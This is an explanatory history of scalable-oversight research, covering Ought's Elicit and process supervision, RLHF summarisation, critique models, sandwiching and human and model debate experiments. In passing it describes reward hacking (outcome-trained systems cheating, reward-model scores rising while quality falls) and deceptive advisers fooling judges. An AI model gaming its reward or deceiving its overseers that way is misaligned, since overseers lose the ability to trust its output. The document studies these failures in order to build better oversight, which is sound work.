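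The first version of Elicit was for judgmental forecasting, in which people assign probabilities to future events. It let them draw their estimates as distributions, track how their beliefs changed and collaborate with others. Ought also built Ergo, a programming library for forecasters. Ought later said this work had shown that many forecasts were held back by the research and reasoning behind them rather than by the forecasting tools. It therefore turned Elicit into a research tool.

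GPT-3 made Ought's product, Elicit, possible. Jungwon Byun and Andreas Stuhlmüller, who led much of Ought's work, compared GPT-3 with GPT-2 in an essay for the OECD. They gave both models two definitions, each followed by the word it defined, and then a third definition, of "catalyst". GPT-3 supplied the word, while GPT-2 produced "A firestorm later". Elicit's literature review was a series of such small tasks. One component searched for papers, another summarised each abstract as an answer to the user's question, and others picked out details such as who took part in a study. Ought reported about 1,500 monthly users in 2021 and roughly 10,000 by August 2022.

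That month Ought held a public question-and-answer session and described Elicit's design as an implementation of factored cognition. Someone asked why it was building a product instead of working directly on alignment. Ought's main answer was that its research was about reasoning in steps that people endorse, which is hard to study without people who care about good reasoning and have real problems to solve. It doubted it would have built a product if it had been working on eliciting latent knowledge. Its staff also liked building things, got better feedback that way, and found the near-term benefits to researchers motivating.

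Ought also hoped to prove with Elicit that a safer design can compete, so that even developers who didn't care about safety might adopt it out of self-interest. This is the most important reason for the turn to a product, because no experiment with album reviews could have achieved it. It was also a demanding goal, since Elicit would have to be as good as systems built without Ought's constraints.

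### Supervising the process

Ought argued for those constraints in April 2022 in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which distinguishes two ways of building an AI system. Developers of an outcome-based system train the whole system to do well on some final measure. In a process-based system, they divide the task into steps that a person can understand, and they supervise each step directly.

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), a section of an essay, uses the example of deciding whether to take iron supplements. A careful person would clarify the question, search for studies, check whether each one was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak studies and summarise the rest. People trust the answer because each step makes sense, not because they have seen how previous answers turned out. Engineers had similar grounds for expecting the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly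 in space. A search engine built this way might rate a page partly on whether its author is an expert, whereas one based on outcomes would be adjusted until users rated its results highly.

Ought thought process supervision would help with questions whose outcomes arrive too late to train on, such as the effects of a policy over thirty years. It also argued that this approach is safer. A powerful system trained on outcomes will eventually cheat if cheating is easier, as in Christiano's story of the hacked cameras. A system built from components with known jobs has less opportunity to cheat, because no component learns from the final score.

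The safety argument depends on supervisors being able to judge the steps. The movie-review judges often couldn't, although the steps were only a few sentences long. A model that learns from people's approval of each step could also learn to produce steps that merely look good. A questioner in the 2022 session raised the related worry that the components might themselves be misaligned. Ought replied that small models with narrow, well-specified tasks are easier to check. That seems right for deciding whether a paragraph mentions a placebo, but it is less clear for the hardest parts of scientific research, which may not divide into such simple tasks.

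The other difficulty, which Ought acknowledged, was that process-based systems had to compete with systems trained end to end. A developer who starts with sensible components can nearly always improve the final score by training them together, but the components then lose their separate meanings. This had already happened in vision and language systems. Ought answered that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would want to switch to process-based ones, and could do so only if somebody had already worked out how to build them, which is an argument against waiting.

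### Wentworth's objection

A few days before the August session, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, attacked the idea of solving problems by factoring them. He called his post an uncharitable rant and said that his considered views were kinder. He targeted amplification with an unlimited tree of helpers, which he called the infinite bureaucracy, and asked why anyone would expect it to work better than real bureaucracies.

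The usual answer, which Christiano and colleagues had given in 2018, is that copies of a model have no office politics. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies work badly even though most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help. He had seen coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who broadly shared the same goals. He also described a problem that doesn't require bad intentions. Suppose a helper far down the tree ignores its task and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is persuasive, each level passes it up, whether or not it is true. In a very large tree, many such messages compete, and the ones best at getting repeated reach the top.

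He accepted that some work divides well, as assembly lines show. But a safety method that relies on splitting has to work for nearly every part of a problem, because one part that nobody can split may ruin the result. An engineer who replied to him gave an example from hardware design. The best fix for what seems to be a laser fault may be to change an algorithm, but only someone who understands both will notice this. Ten people can manage by constantly explaining things to each other, but a hundred people with a tenth of the time each probably can't.

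Rohin Shah thought the comparison with bureaucracies missed several differences. People could design an elaborate set of procedures once and have every copy of a model follow it, whereas a human organisation has to train each employee. The models would also be trained to do a task, and need not have human ambitions. Before the relay experiment began, Shah had predicted that one problem would take the relay more than 50 times as long as it would take one person, because explaining half-finished work to a stranger is so hard. He therefore saw a poor result with ten-minute turns and no practised procedure as little reason to give up on the idea.

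Wentworth accepted the point about shared procedures but thought that, if so much depended on them, testing them with people should be a high priority. He credited Ought with roughly this kind of work and knew of nobody else doing it, but Ought had stopped that work more than two years earlier. The movie-review study supports part of his case, because sincere judges made mistakes when they lost the context, even with no office politics involved. It can't settle the disagreement, because Ought never got as far as testing well-trained people with a good procedure on large trees.

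### What Elicit's developers measured

Ought's next substantial evidence came from programs that call language models. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) tried to improve how Elicit answers questions about papers. They started with a simple program, compared its output with correct answers written by people, and found the step that had failed. They split or rewrote that step and tried again. To make this easier, they built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), which displays every call to a language model with its input and output.

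Elicit's existing method picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and had a version of GPT-3 answer from it. Reppert and colleagues measured their improvements on papers they had held back for testing.

| Task | Test size | Existing method | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did this trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
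| Questions about language-technology papers (QASPER dataset) | 100 | 38% | 69% |

For the placebo question, they first wrote a program that copied how they read a paper themselves. It listed the groups in the trial, described each one, and asked whether any had received a placebo. The program also used a cruder method, which asked whether each paragraph showed that there was a placebo and then combined the answers. The cruder method produced almost all of the improvement. Whenever the first method found a likely placebo group, it then raised the possibility that participants might have guessed which group they were in, and so reached no conclusion. A simple program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% without any language model, though it was very bad at describing the placebo.

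The third task is a better test because papers discuss adherence in many different ways. Most of the existing method's errors came from picking the wrong paragraph and then reporting that the answer wasn't there. To fix this, Reppert and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned, for each paragraph, to the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". If it was low, the paragraph was probably relevant. The program could then answer from several relevant paragraphs at once. This raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, and showing the model a few worked examples raised it to 70%.

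So roughly half of that gain came from examples, which could improve a single call to a model just as well. Extra steps could also lower accuracy, which fell from 61% to 54% on adherence when the program reviewed its chosen paragraphs and discarded some. The method that worked best for adherence also worked best on QASPER, whose questions come from a different field, so the improvements weren't limited to medical trials.

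Unlike the experiments with people, these results showed that splitting a task into steps in a fairly simple way, designed by a programmer, could make a language model noticeably more accurate on tasks that real users cared about and let developers see which step had failed. The study also suggested that copying human reasoning isn't necessarily the best way to split a task for a model.

It did not test the difficult part of factored cognition. The human supervisors always had the correct answer, which scalable oversight can't assume. Nobody was trying to deceive them, whereas the album-review game had a dishonest expert. The splits were mostly shallow, and Reppert and colleagues said the splits helped mainly by letting the model make better use of a long document. That advantage shrinks as models get better at reading long documents on their own.

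The study also didn't show that process-based systems can compete, since it didn't compare them with a system trained end to end on the same questions. Reppert and colleagues thought process supervision was ahead in early 2023 because models were still too weak to do complex tasks in one go. They expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush it" on performance unless infrastructure got much better. If they were right, Elicit succeeded early on partly because models were weak, and stronger models would be a better test of whether its approach could compete.

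### Commercial pressure and faster AI

Some readers worried about how a product would affect Ought, and one asked whether it should care less about commercial success and more about designing safe systems. Ought answered that, as a non-profit, it had no obligation to make money and would pursue commercial success only as far as this served better reasoning. That protection ended in 2023, when Elicit separated from Ought and became a public benefit corporation, which may seek profit but also commits itself to a public purpose. Customers of a research assistant such as Elicit pay for accurate answers and saved time, so they have little reason to pay for an experiment on whether reasoning can be split into ever smaller pieces, especially if a single call to a newer model gives an equally good answer.

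*Iterated Decomposition* appears to be Ought's last substantial study of factored cognition. This doesn't prove that commercial pressure ended the research, because stronger models had also made its main technique less necessary. But the two causes reinforce each other, since a team that must keep a product competitive will stop splitting tasks into parts when that no longer improves the answers, even if it would have made the system easier to supervise.

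Other readers feared that a tool for better reasoning would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Ought replied that if Elicit was useful enough to do that, it would be about equally useful for safety research. This argument is weak if many more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe, because the larger group would then get most of the benefit. Ought said it would favour safety researchers, but admitted it wasn't yet doing this very well. The harm was probably small, since Elicit relied heavily on models that other organisations had already built.

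Work on process supervision lasted longer outside Ought. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback*, compared the two kinds of training directly. According to Reppert and colleagues' summary, process-based training produced better reasoning steps but required more human labelling. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a model trained to judge individual steps was much more reliable at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers, though OpenAI didn't know whether this would hold outside mathematics. Both projects studied the written steps of maths solutions, which is much narrower than Ought's plan to build whole systems from separate parts.

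A version closer to Ought's safety argument also survived. *Thoughts on process based supervision* traces the idea through Ought's essay to Christiano, and a note added in January 2025 gives it a newer name, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). Under MONA, an AI system learns to choose steps that its overseers approve of, and the overseers consider the long-term consequences. MONA keeps Ought's rule against training on distant outcomes, but it doesn't require breaking the thinking into pieces small enough for a person to work on without seeing the rest.

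## What could be tested with the models of 2020 to 2022?

Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic used real language models to test parts that debate or amplification would need, such as a model that learns from people's judgements of text, or one that points out mistakes a person has missed. None of these studies had two models debate each other.

### Learning from people's preferences

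Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), a team at OpenAI under Christiano, trained models to write summaries that people like. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they paid people to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post and collected 64,832 of these comparisons.

A second model, the reward model, learned to predict the choices. It gives each summary y of a post x a score r(x, y), and the gap between two scores sets the probability that a person prefers the first summary:

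P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

If two summaries have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises it to about 73%. Training then used these scores to improve the summarising model, so people didn't have to judge each new summary. Irving and colleagues had proposed the same approach for debate, where a model of the judge would decide most games.

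A reward model is reliable only for text similar to what it has seen, so the full reward includes a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here π₀ is the probability that the model would have written the summary before this training, π is the probability now, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the model drifts further from its original way of writing.

People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit authors' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the authors, the figure was 43%. Part of this is explained by the trained models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their scores by about five percentage points.

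The most important result for debate came from Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a series of summarization models against an early reward model, each with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model. The summaries improved and then got worse, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. Eventually the scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Debaters trained against a model of the judge could fail in the same way, by learning arguments that score well with the model but would not persuade a person.

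The team also learned that getting good human judgements takes a lot of work. In an earlier project, from 2019, labellers had been happy with summaries that the researchers thought were poor. This time the researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. By 2025, training on human preferences was a routine step in building chatbots, and developers often supplemented it with ratings from other models or with automatic checks.

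### Summarising books that the supervisor hasn't read

Stiennon and colleagues wanted to move on to tasks whose results people can't easily judge, and to train models to help people judge them. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues did this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), using novels averaging more than 100,000 words. Their model, GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time.

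A simple program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one. The program joins these summaries, the model summarises the result, and so on until one summary remains. Each step shortens the text by a factor of five to ten, so a 100,000-word novel might shrink to 10,000 words, then 1,000, then a few paragraphs. Where there is room, the model's input also includes its summaries of earlier parts of the book.

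Wu and colleagues described their method of summarising novels as iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. The person judging the final summary compares it with the summaries one level down, without reading the novel. If labellers had needed to read the novel, each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model could not have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but the average human summary was much better. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

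The result was mixed evidence for amplification. The method produced believable summaries of whole books from supervision of small pieces. But training at the higher levels, where amplification is supposed to help, didn't improve the summaries. A model trained only on the first ten or so passages and the summary joining them did about as well as models trained on the whole tree, and the last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Mistakes also accumulated from the lower levels to the higher ones, as they had in the 2018 puzzles. Wu and colleagues left out the distillation step because no model they had could take in a whole book.

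Splitting the book caused errors of its own. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Ought's movie-review judges had made the same kind of mistake. A person who reads only the upper summaries has no reason to doubt the proposal. In a debate, an opponent who had read the chapter could direct the judge to the relevant passage, so this failure is an argument for adding an opponent to the tree. Models of 2025 could read most novels in one go, so summarizing a book no longer required splitting it.

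### Pointing out flaws

Debate assumes that a model can find a flaw in an answer and explain it to a person. At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this directly in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), training models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the question is where a story about a quiet king takes place, and the answer given is a medieval kingdom. According to the critique, the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, because the king is "Minecraft Steve".

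Labellers had to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Half of them also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. Some summaries came from the model, some from people doing their best, and some from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw and later checked whether the labellers had found it.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
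| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model summaries in which the labeller found any flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Across all the summaries, labellers reported about 50% more criticisms when they had help. A labeller who sees eight critiques might accept bad ones, which would inflate this count, so the hidden flaws are the best evidence. The share of valid criticisms hardly fell, so most of the gain seems real. But many of the extra criticisms were minor, and even with help, labellers missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

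Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but that the models' ability to criticise their own work grew faster. This is encouraging for debate, which needs critics to keep up with the systems they criticise. The trend was less clear on their artificial tasks, however, and they saw no strong reason to think it was fundamental.

They also asked whether a model can detect flaws that it can't explain. To measure this, they had the model write two answers to a question and used two methods to choose the better one. In the first, the model estimated the probability that each answer had a flaw, and they kept the answer with the lower probability. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how serious each criticism was, and they kept the answer with the less serious criticism. If the first method picks better answers,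 the model is detecting something that its critiques don't convey.

The first way picked better answers for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, while the second did better for addition and reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models grew. Barnes had been in a similar position in the physics debate about water pipes. A debater in that position loses to an obfuscated argument no matter how well it can tell true answers from false ones.

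The gap could exist even if the model isn't withholding an explanation. Saunders and colleagues pointed out that the model might have learned to associate a particular labeller's writing style with mistakes. It would then have reason to doubt that labeller's answer without having detected any flaw in it.

The study tested only one move of a debate, since nobody answered the critiques. The model learned by imitating human critics, so it had no incentive to invent a convincing objection to a good summary. The task was also easy enough for people to do alone in about ten minutes. By 2025, researchers were planning for a harder version with a full exchange. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Irving co-wrote at the UK AI Security Institute, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider using one superhuman system to point out flaws in another's output through debate.

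### Quotations and conversation at DeepMind

At DeepMind, Irving worked on how the judge can check a fact at the end of a debate. If debaters can appeal only to facts that everyone knows, they can't settle much. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model, to answer a question and support the answer with a quotation from a web page. The program forces each quotation to match the source exactly, so the model can choose a misleading passage but can't make one up.

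People judged whether each of GopherCite's answers was a plausible reply and whether the quotation given with it proved it. GopherCite met both standards on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. When it declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

A quotation can support a false answer, and GopherCite sometimes chose misleading evidence even from reputable sources. Menick and colleagues suggested debate as a possible remedy, because an opponent could show the judge what the quotation leaves out. They also intended quoting to be a component of larger tasks such as "open-ended dialogue or debate".

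Irving was more explicit in July 2022 on Filan's podcast, AXRP, where he presented two DeepMind projects as preparation for debate while the work was going on. He said that GopherCite extended the kinds of facts on which a debate can end, and that the plan was to move from single quotations to models answering each other with opposing quotations. In the other project, one language model looked for questions that would make another misbehave. He called this a very primitive example of debate's self-play.

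He also explained why he had moved on from summaries. OpenAI had chosen them partly because a judge seemed to need only the article. But good summaries explain jargon or convert currencies, which takes outside knowledge. Letting people ask about anything and the model look things up would reveal more of the problems a real system would face.

Two months after the interview, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) introduced Sparrow, a question-answering chatbot that can search Google and show the user the result as evidence. Sparrow fits the aim that Irving, the paper's last author, described in the interview, of having people and machines talk problems through, but the interview came too early to show that he saw Sparrow as preparation for debate. By 2025, chatbots that search the web and cite their sources were common products.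 They give the judge evidence to check, but no opponent with an incentive to find fault with it.

### Cotra's proposal and the first sandwiching experiment

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy argued in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) that more researchers should work this way. She noted that GPT-3 had been trained on so much text about illness that it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. It didn't reliably do so, because it had been trained to produce likely continuations of a text, and a likely continuation may be what a random internet user would write. She called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it could outperform the people supervising it at some task, and proposed finding ways to get the best performance out of such models.

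She wanted tasks with no automatic score. A program for the board game Go can train on wins and losses, but nobody has a formula for good health advice. Supervising a model that knows more than its supervisors about such tasks would be practice for supervising much more capable systems.

Cotra's proposal included an experiment called sandwiching, which uses a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, except that the experts can tell them whether they succeeded.

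One reader worried that the problem would be too easy, since a developer could train the model on expert advice. Cotra's rule against any expert data in training is meant to prevent that. Another reader thought it might be too hard, because people have faced similar problems for centuries without finding a good solution. For example, a business owner who needs a contract doesn't know the law, and their lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. Cotra agreed that work which merely looks good to non-experts was a major danger, and thought that attempts at sandwiching could lead to the ideas needed to prevent it.

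A third objection was that Cotra had overlooked toy models, which are popular in machine learning because they isolate a problem. They also require fewer resources and are easier to understand. But the digit game had no judge who could misread an argument, while Cotra's approach could study real people supervising a real model.

Another reader asked whether this wasn't already standard, citing the Reddit study. Cotra answered that other kinds of safety research had taken up far more time and money. She also thought nobody had yet published a case in which the model could outdo its trainers in judgement as well as in writing.

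Anthropic ran the first sandwiching experiment the following year. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people 100 multiple-choice questions to answer with a 52-billion-parameter chatbot and another 100 to answer alone. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exams. The other had five minutes for each question from QuALITY, which tests understanding of short stories of roughly 5,000 words. The chatbot could read the whole story, but a person couldn't finish it in five minutes.

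| | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined answers of four people with the chatbot | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone. They learned to trust it on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some restarted the conversation and asked about each possible answer separately, to see if the chatbot contradicted itself. With the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked it up, much as GopherCite's raters did.

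People using the chatbot also became too confident. On most of the exam questions, the combined answer had the highest possible confidence, which counted as 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Some people accepted false statements because the chatbot sounded sure and they had no way to check.

The experiment was small and more lenient than Cotra's proposal. Each group had five people, and Bowman and colleagues dropped one from each because that person, working alone, did better than the chatbot. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which of their methods worked, which supervisors of a superhuman system could not do. The researchers used existing answer keys instead of experts and did not retrain the chatbot.

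The chatbot in Bowman and colleagues' experiment was trying to help, whereas a debater defending a wrong answer would look for the most persuasive case for it. They saw this as a reason to combine debate with sandwiching, since even a well-behaved model is a hard test for the judge when it has to argue for something false. Their experiment gave later debate work a baseline, because debate isn't worth the trouble if it helps people less than an ordinary chat with one model.

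In a talk called *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman later described debate between AI systems, with a human judge, as his group's main project of this kind. Other researchers replaced the human non-experts with a small model and trained a larger one on its imperfect labels. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) lists this method, weak-to-strong generalisation, among those that researchers have tested by sandwiching. The exam questions are now too easy, because by 2025 leading models scored around 90% on MMLU, leaving little gap between them and the experts.

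### How early could these studies have started?

The dates below are estimates of when a suitable model first existed, based on what each study asked of it.

| Study | What the model had to do | Earliest likely date | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Write a fluent short summary | 2019 | September 2020 |
| Wu and colleagues | Summarise a passage, then combine summaries | Mid-2020 | September 2021 |
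| Menick and colleagues | Answer from a web page and quote it | 2020 or 2021 | March 2022 |
| Saunders and colleagues | Explain a flaw that a careful reader missed | 2021 | June 2022 |
| Bowman and colleagues | Know more than a layperson and discuss it | 2021 or 2022 | November 2022 |

The first date is the most certain, because the 2019 project had already trained summarising models on human preferences. The book study needed GPT-3, which appeared in May 2020. A version with 6 billion parameters did worse but still produced summaries. OpenAI also built a system on GPT-3 that cited web sources, at about the same time as GopherCite. DeepMind had its own model draft example answers for people to select from, which saved the expense of having people write them. Menick and colleagues said this approach had only recently become possible.

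Some of the delay with critiques was unavoidable. Saunders and colleagues believed that models had "only recently reached a scale where critiquing on realistic tasks is possible". Their larger models clearly benefited from trying to improve their own answers, while the smallest gained little or nothing.

Bowman's experiment would also have been difficult in 2020. GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU that year, below the 57% that the participants later scored on their own, so on most subjects its answers couldn't have been more accurate than theirs. A 5,000-word story wouldn't have fitted into its 2,048-token context window. A smaller version was possible with shorter texts or topics on which GPT-3 did well, but few people were looking for such topics before Cotra's post.

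Most of the gaps between the last two columns are a year or more, and much of that time probably went into the work itself. Training the larger Reddit model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days (GPUs are the chips used for training), and the comparisons took labellers thousands of hours. Few groups outside the big laboratories could have paid for this or had permission to retrain the models. By 2022 outsiders had a cheaper option, since Saunders and colleagues found that OpenAI's publicly available models wrote surprisingly helpful critiques when simply asked to.

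By 2022, the people running these studies no longer thought debate had to wait for better models. Saunders and colleagues wrote in June that researchers could use existing models to test schemes similar to debate, and in November Bowman and colleagues called for trials of debate itself. But in that year's reading-comprehension debates, people still wrote the arguments.

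## What did the renewed debate experiments show from 2022 on?

In 2022, researchers at New York University began testing debate on people again. They wanted to eventually train models to argue for competing answers, and first checked whether such arguments would help human readers. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue about short stories, most of them science fiction. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading test that Anthropic used later that year in its sandwiching experiment. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. A writer read the whole story and argued for one of the two in at most 500 characters, with up to three short quotations.

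The judges, 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds with the story to choose an answer. They saw either the story alone, the story with quotations, or the story with quotations and both arguments. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer had attracted both hurried and careful readers in earlier tests. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The quotations helped, probably by sending hurried judges to the right page, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy.

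Neither writer had answered the other's argument, so the next step was to add rebuttals. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They used new writers, gave judges five minutes for each judgement, and kept only the better half of the judges from a pilot. In one story, an alien ship has captured some people, and its main concern is to deliver them unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer says that the masters are bounty hunters. The writer defending it said that the context pointed to bounty hunters, and the opposing writer replied that the story never mentions any.

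Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time. When judges had a strong incentive to abstain if unsure, the figures were 66.7% and 64.7%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

These null results were weak evidence about debate as Irving and colleagues had described it. The judges could search the story themselves, so even without arguments they got about three-quarters of the answers right. They couldn't ask questions, and the writers never learned what confused the judges. Nearly a quarter of the workers surveyed after the first experiment said they had decided to ignore the arguments because they didn't trust them. Parrish and colleagues warned against reading much into the first result. But the experiments did show that a few well-chosen quotations are a strong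 baseline to compare debate with, and most later studies left out that comparison.

### Practised debaters

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used the same kind of question but changed almost everything else.

| | One turn (2022) | Two turns (2022) | Longer debates (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who argued | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly university debaters |
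| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | 5 minutes per judgement | Quotations only |
| Could the judge ask questions? | No | No | Yes |
| Length | One argument each | Argument and rebuttal | Until the judge stops, 2.7 rounds on average |
| Comparison | Quotations without arguments | Quotations without arguments | One adviser, wrong half the time |
| Result | No gain | No gain | 84% against 74% |

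The last column shows the comparison condition, consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who has read the story and argues for a randomly assigned answer. The adviser gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge reads equally long arguments in both formats. Michael and colleagues chose consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human ratings, in which a model may learn to defend whatever people find convincing. Consultancy also resembles ordinary chatbot use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

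The ten-point difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Debate helped mainly by preventing deception. In consultancies, dishonest human advisers deceived the judge 40% of the time, because nobody pointed out what they had left out. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies and revealed less of the story, so extra evidence can't explain the judges' higher accuracy.

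Judges' scores rewarded both honesty about their confidence and brevity:

S = log₂ p − 0.05t.

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who says 50–50 at the start scores −1. A judge who asks for two more rounds and ends at 90% scores about −0.25 if the 90% is on the right answer and about −3.4 if it is on the wrong one. Human debates averaged −0.89, only slightly better than answering 50–50 at the start. Human consultancies averaged −1.24. Confident mistakes therefore cancelled most of what judges gained from debates and outweighed what they gained from consultancies.

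OpenAI's team had wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time. Michael's judges fell short of this overall, but each judge in the better half got at least 90% of their debates right. Some questions were ambiguous, and the researchers estimated that nobody could have scored above about 92.5%.

So much changed at once that nobody can say which change produced the success. Using practised debaters and letting the judge speak, as Irving had recommended after the early trials at OpenAI, probably both helped. The baseline also changed. Parrish's experiments tested whether arguments add anything to quotations, while Michael's tested whether two advisers are better than one who may be lying, so the negative result in the first and the positive result in the second could both be right. The 2023 study also had only 19 participants, and it added consultancy several months after debates had begun,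 so practice or a change in who took part could account for some of the difference between debate and consultancy.

Michael and colleagues also let GPT-4 argue. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, so having an opponent made no detectable difference. As a consultant, GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it did so, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer. It also repeated itself, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already appeared. As of 2023, skilled people were still better stand-ins for a future debater than the best available model.

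### Were the models of 2023 strong enough?

In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) asked whether models at the level of Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, could support research on debate. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed because the models ignored their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore had each debater write a single opening statement, without seeing the other's, and try to anticipate objections.

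The task was again QuALITY. The judge, also a model, could not see the story. A program marked each quotation as verified only if it matched the story. The debater trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward was the judge's score for its answer minus the judge's score for the opposing answer. In some runs, the judge also learned from the correct answers.

On 500 questions held back from training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers got about 67% right, and training didn't improve it. Seeing the arguments therefore raised accuracy by about six percentage points at the start of training and nearly eleven at the end. Later versions of the debater beat earlier ones more often, and a reading of about 30 debates suggested they found better evidence.

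Radhakrishnan concluded that debate had shown enough promise in a simple, constrained setting to justify further work. But judges were not clearly more accurate when both debaters were stronger, which is the effect that would make debate useful for supervising future systems. Radhakrishnan thought the models' limited abilities were the likely cause. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't rule out a weakness in debate itself. When the debaters were unequal, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on which side had the stronger one.

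### Missing text and missing skill

A judge may need help because they lack information or because they lack skill. In the story experiments, the judge doesn't have the text, and verified quotations supply part of it. In a hard mathematics problem, the judge has all the information but lacks the skill to tell whether the answer is right. Supervising a superhuman system would probably involve both problems, but quotations address only the lack of information.

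Debate did well in 2024 when the judge could not read the text being debated. According to a review of this work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive raised accuracy further. Anthropic had looked for this trend and not clearly found it. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by having them write several arguments and using the one the judge found most convincing.

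Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, instead trained the debaters, also using stories hidden from the judge. They included a version of consultancy in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer, from advisers who never respond to each other.

| Judge's accuracy | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
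| One adviser | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two separate advisers | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat a single adviser by nine points on both the easier and the harder questions. On the easier questions, nearly all of that gain came from hearing a case for each answer. On the harder ones, debate added 3.7 points beyond the gain from hearing both cases. Judges were as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates. This fits poorly with the theory, because following a single chain of replies is supposed to tell the judge about all the arguments nobody made. If one statement from each side is enough, the debaters are mostly supplying evidence.

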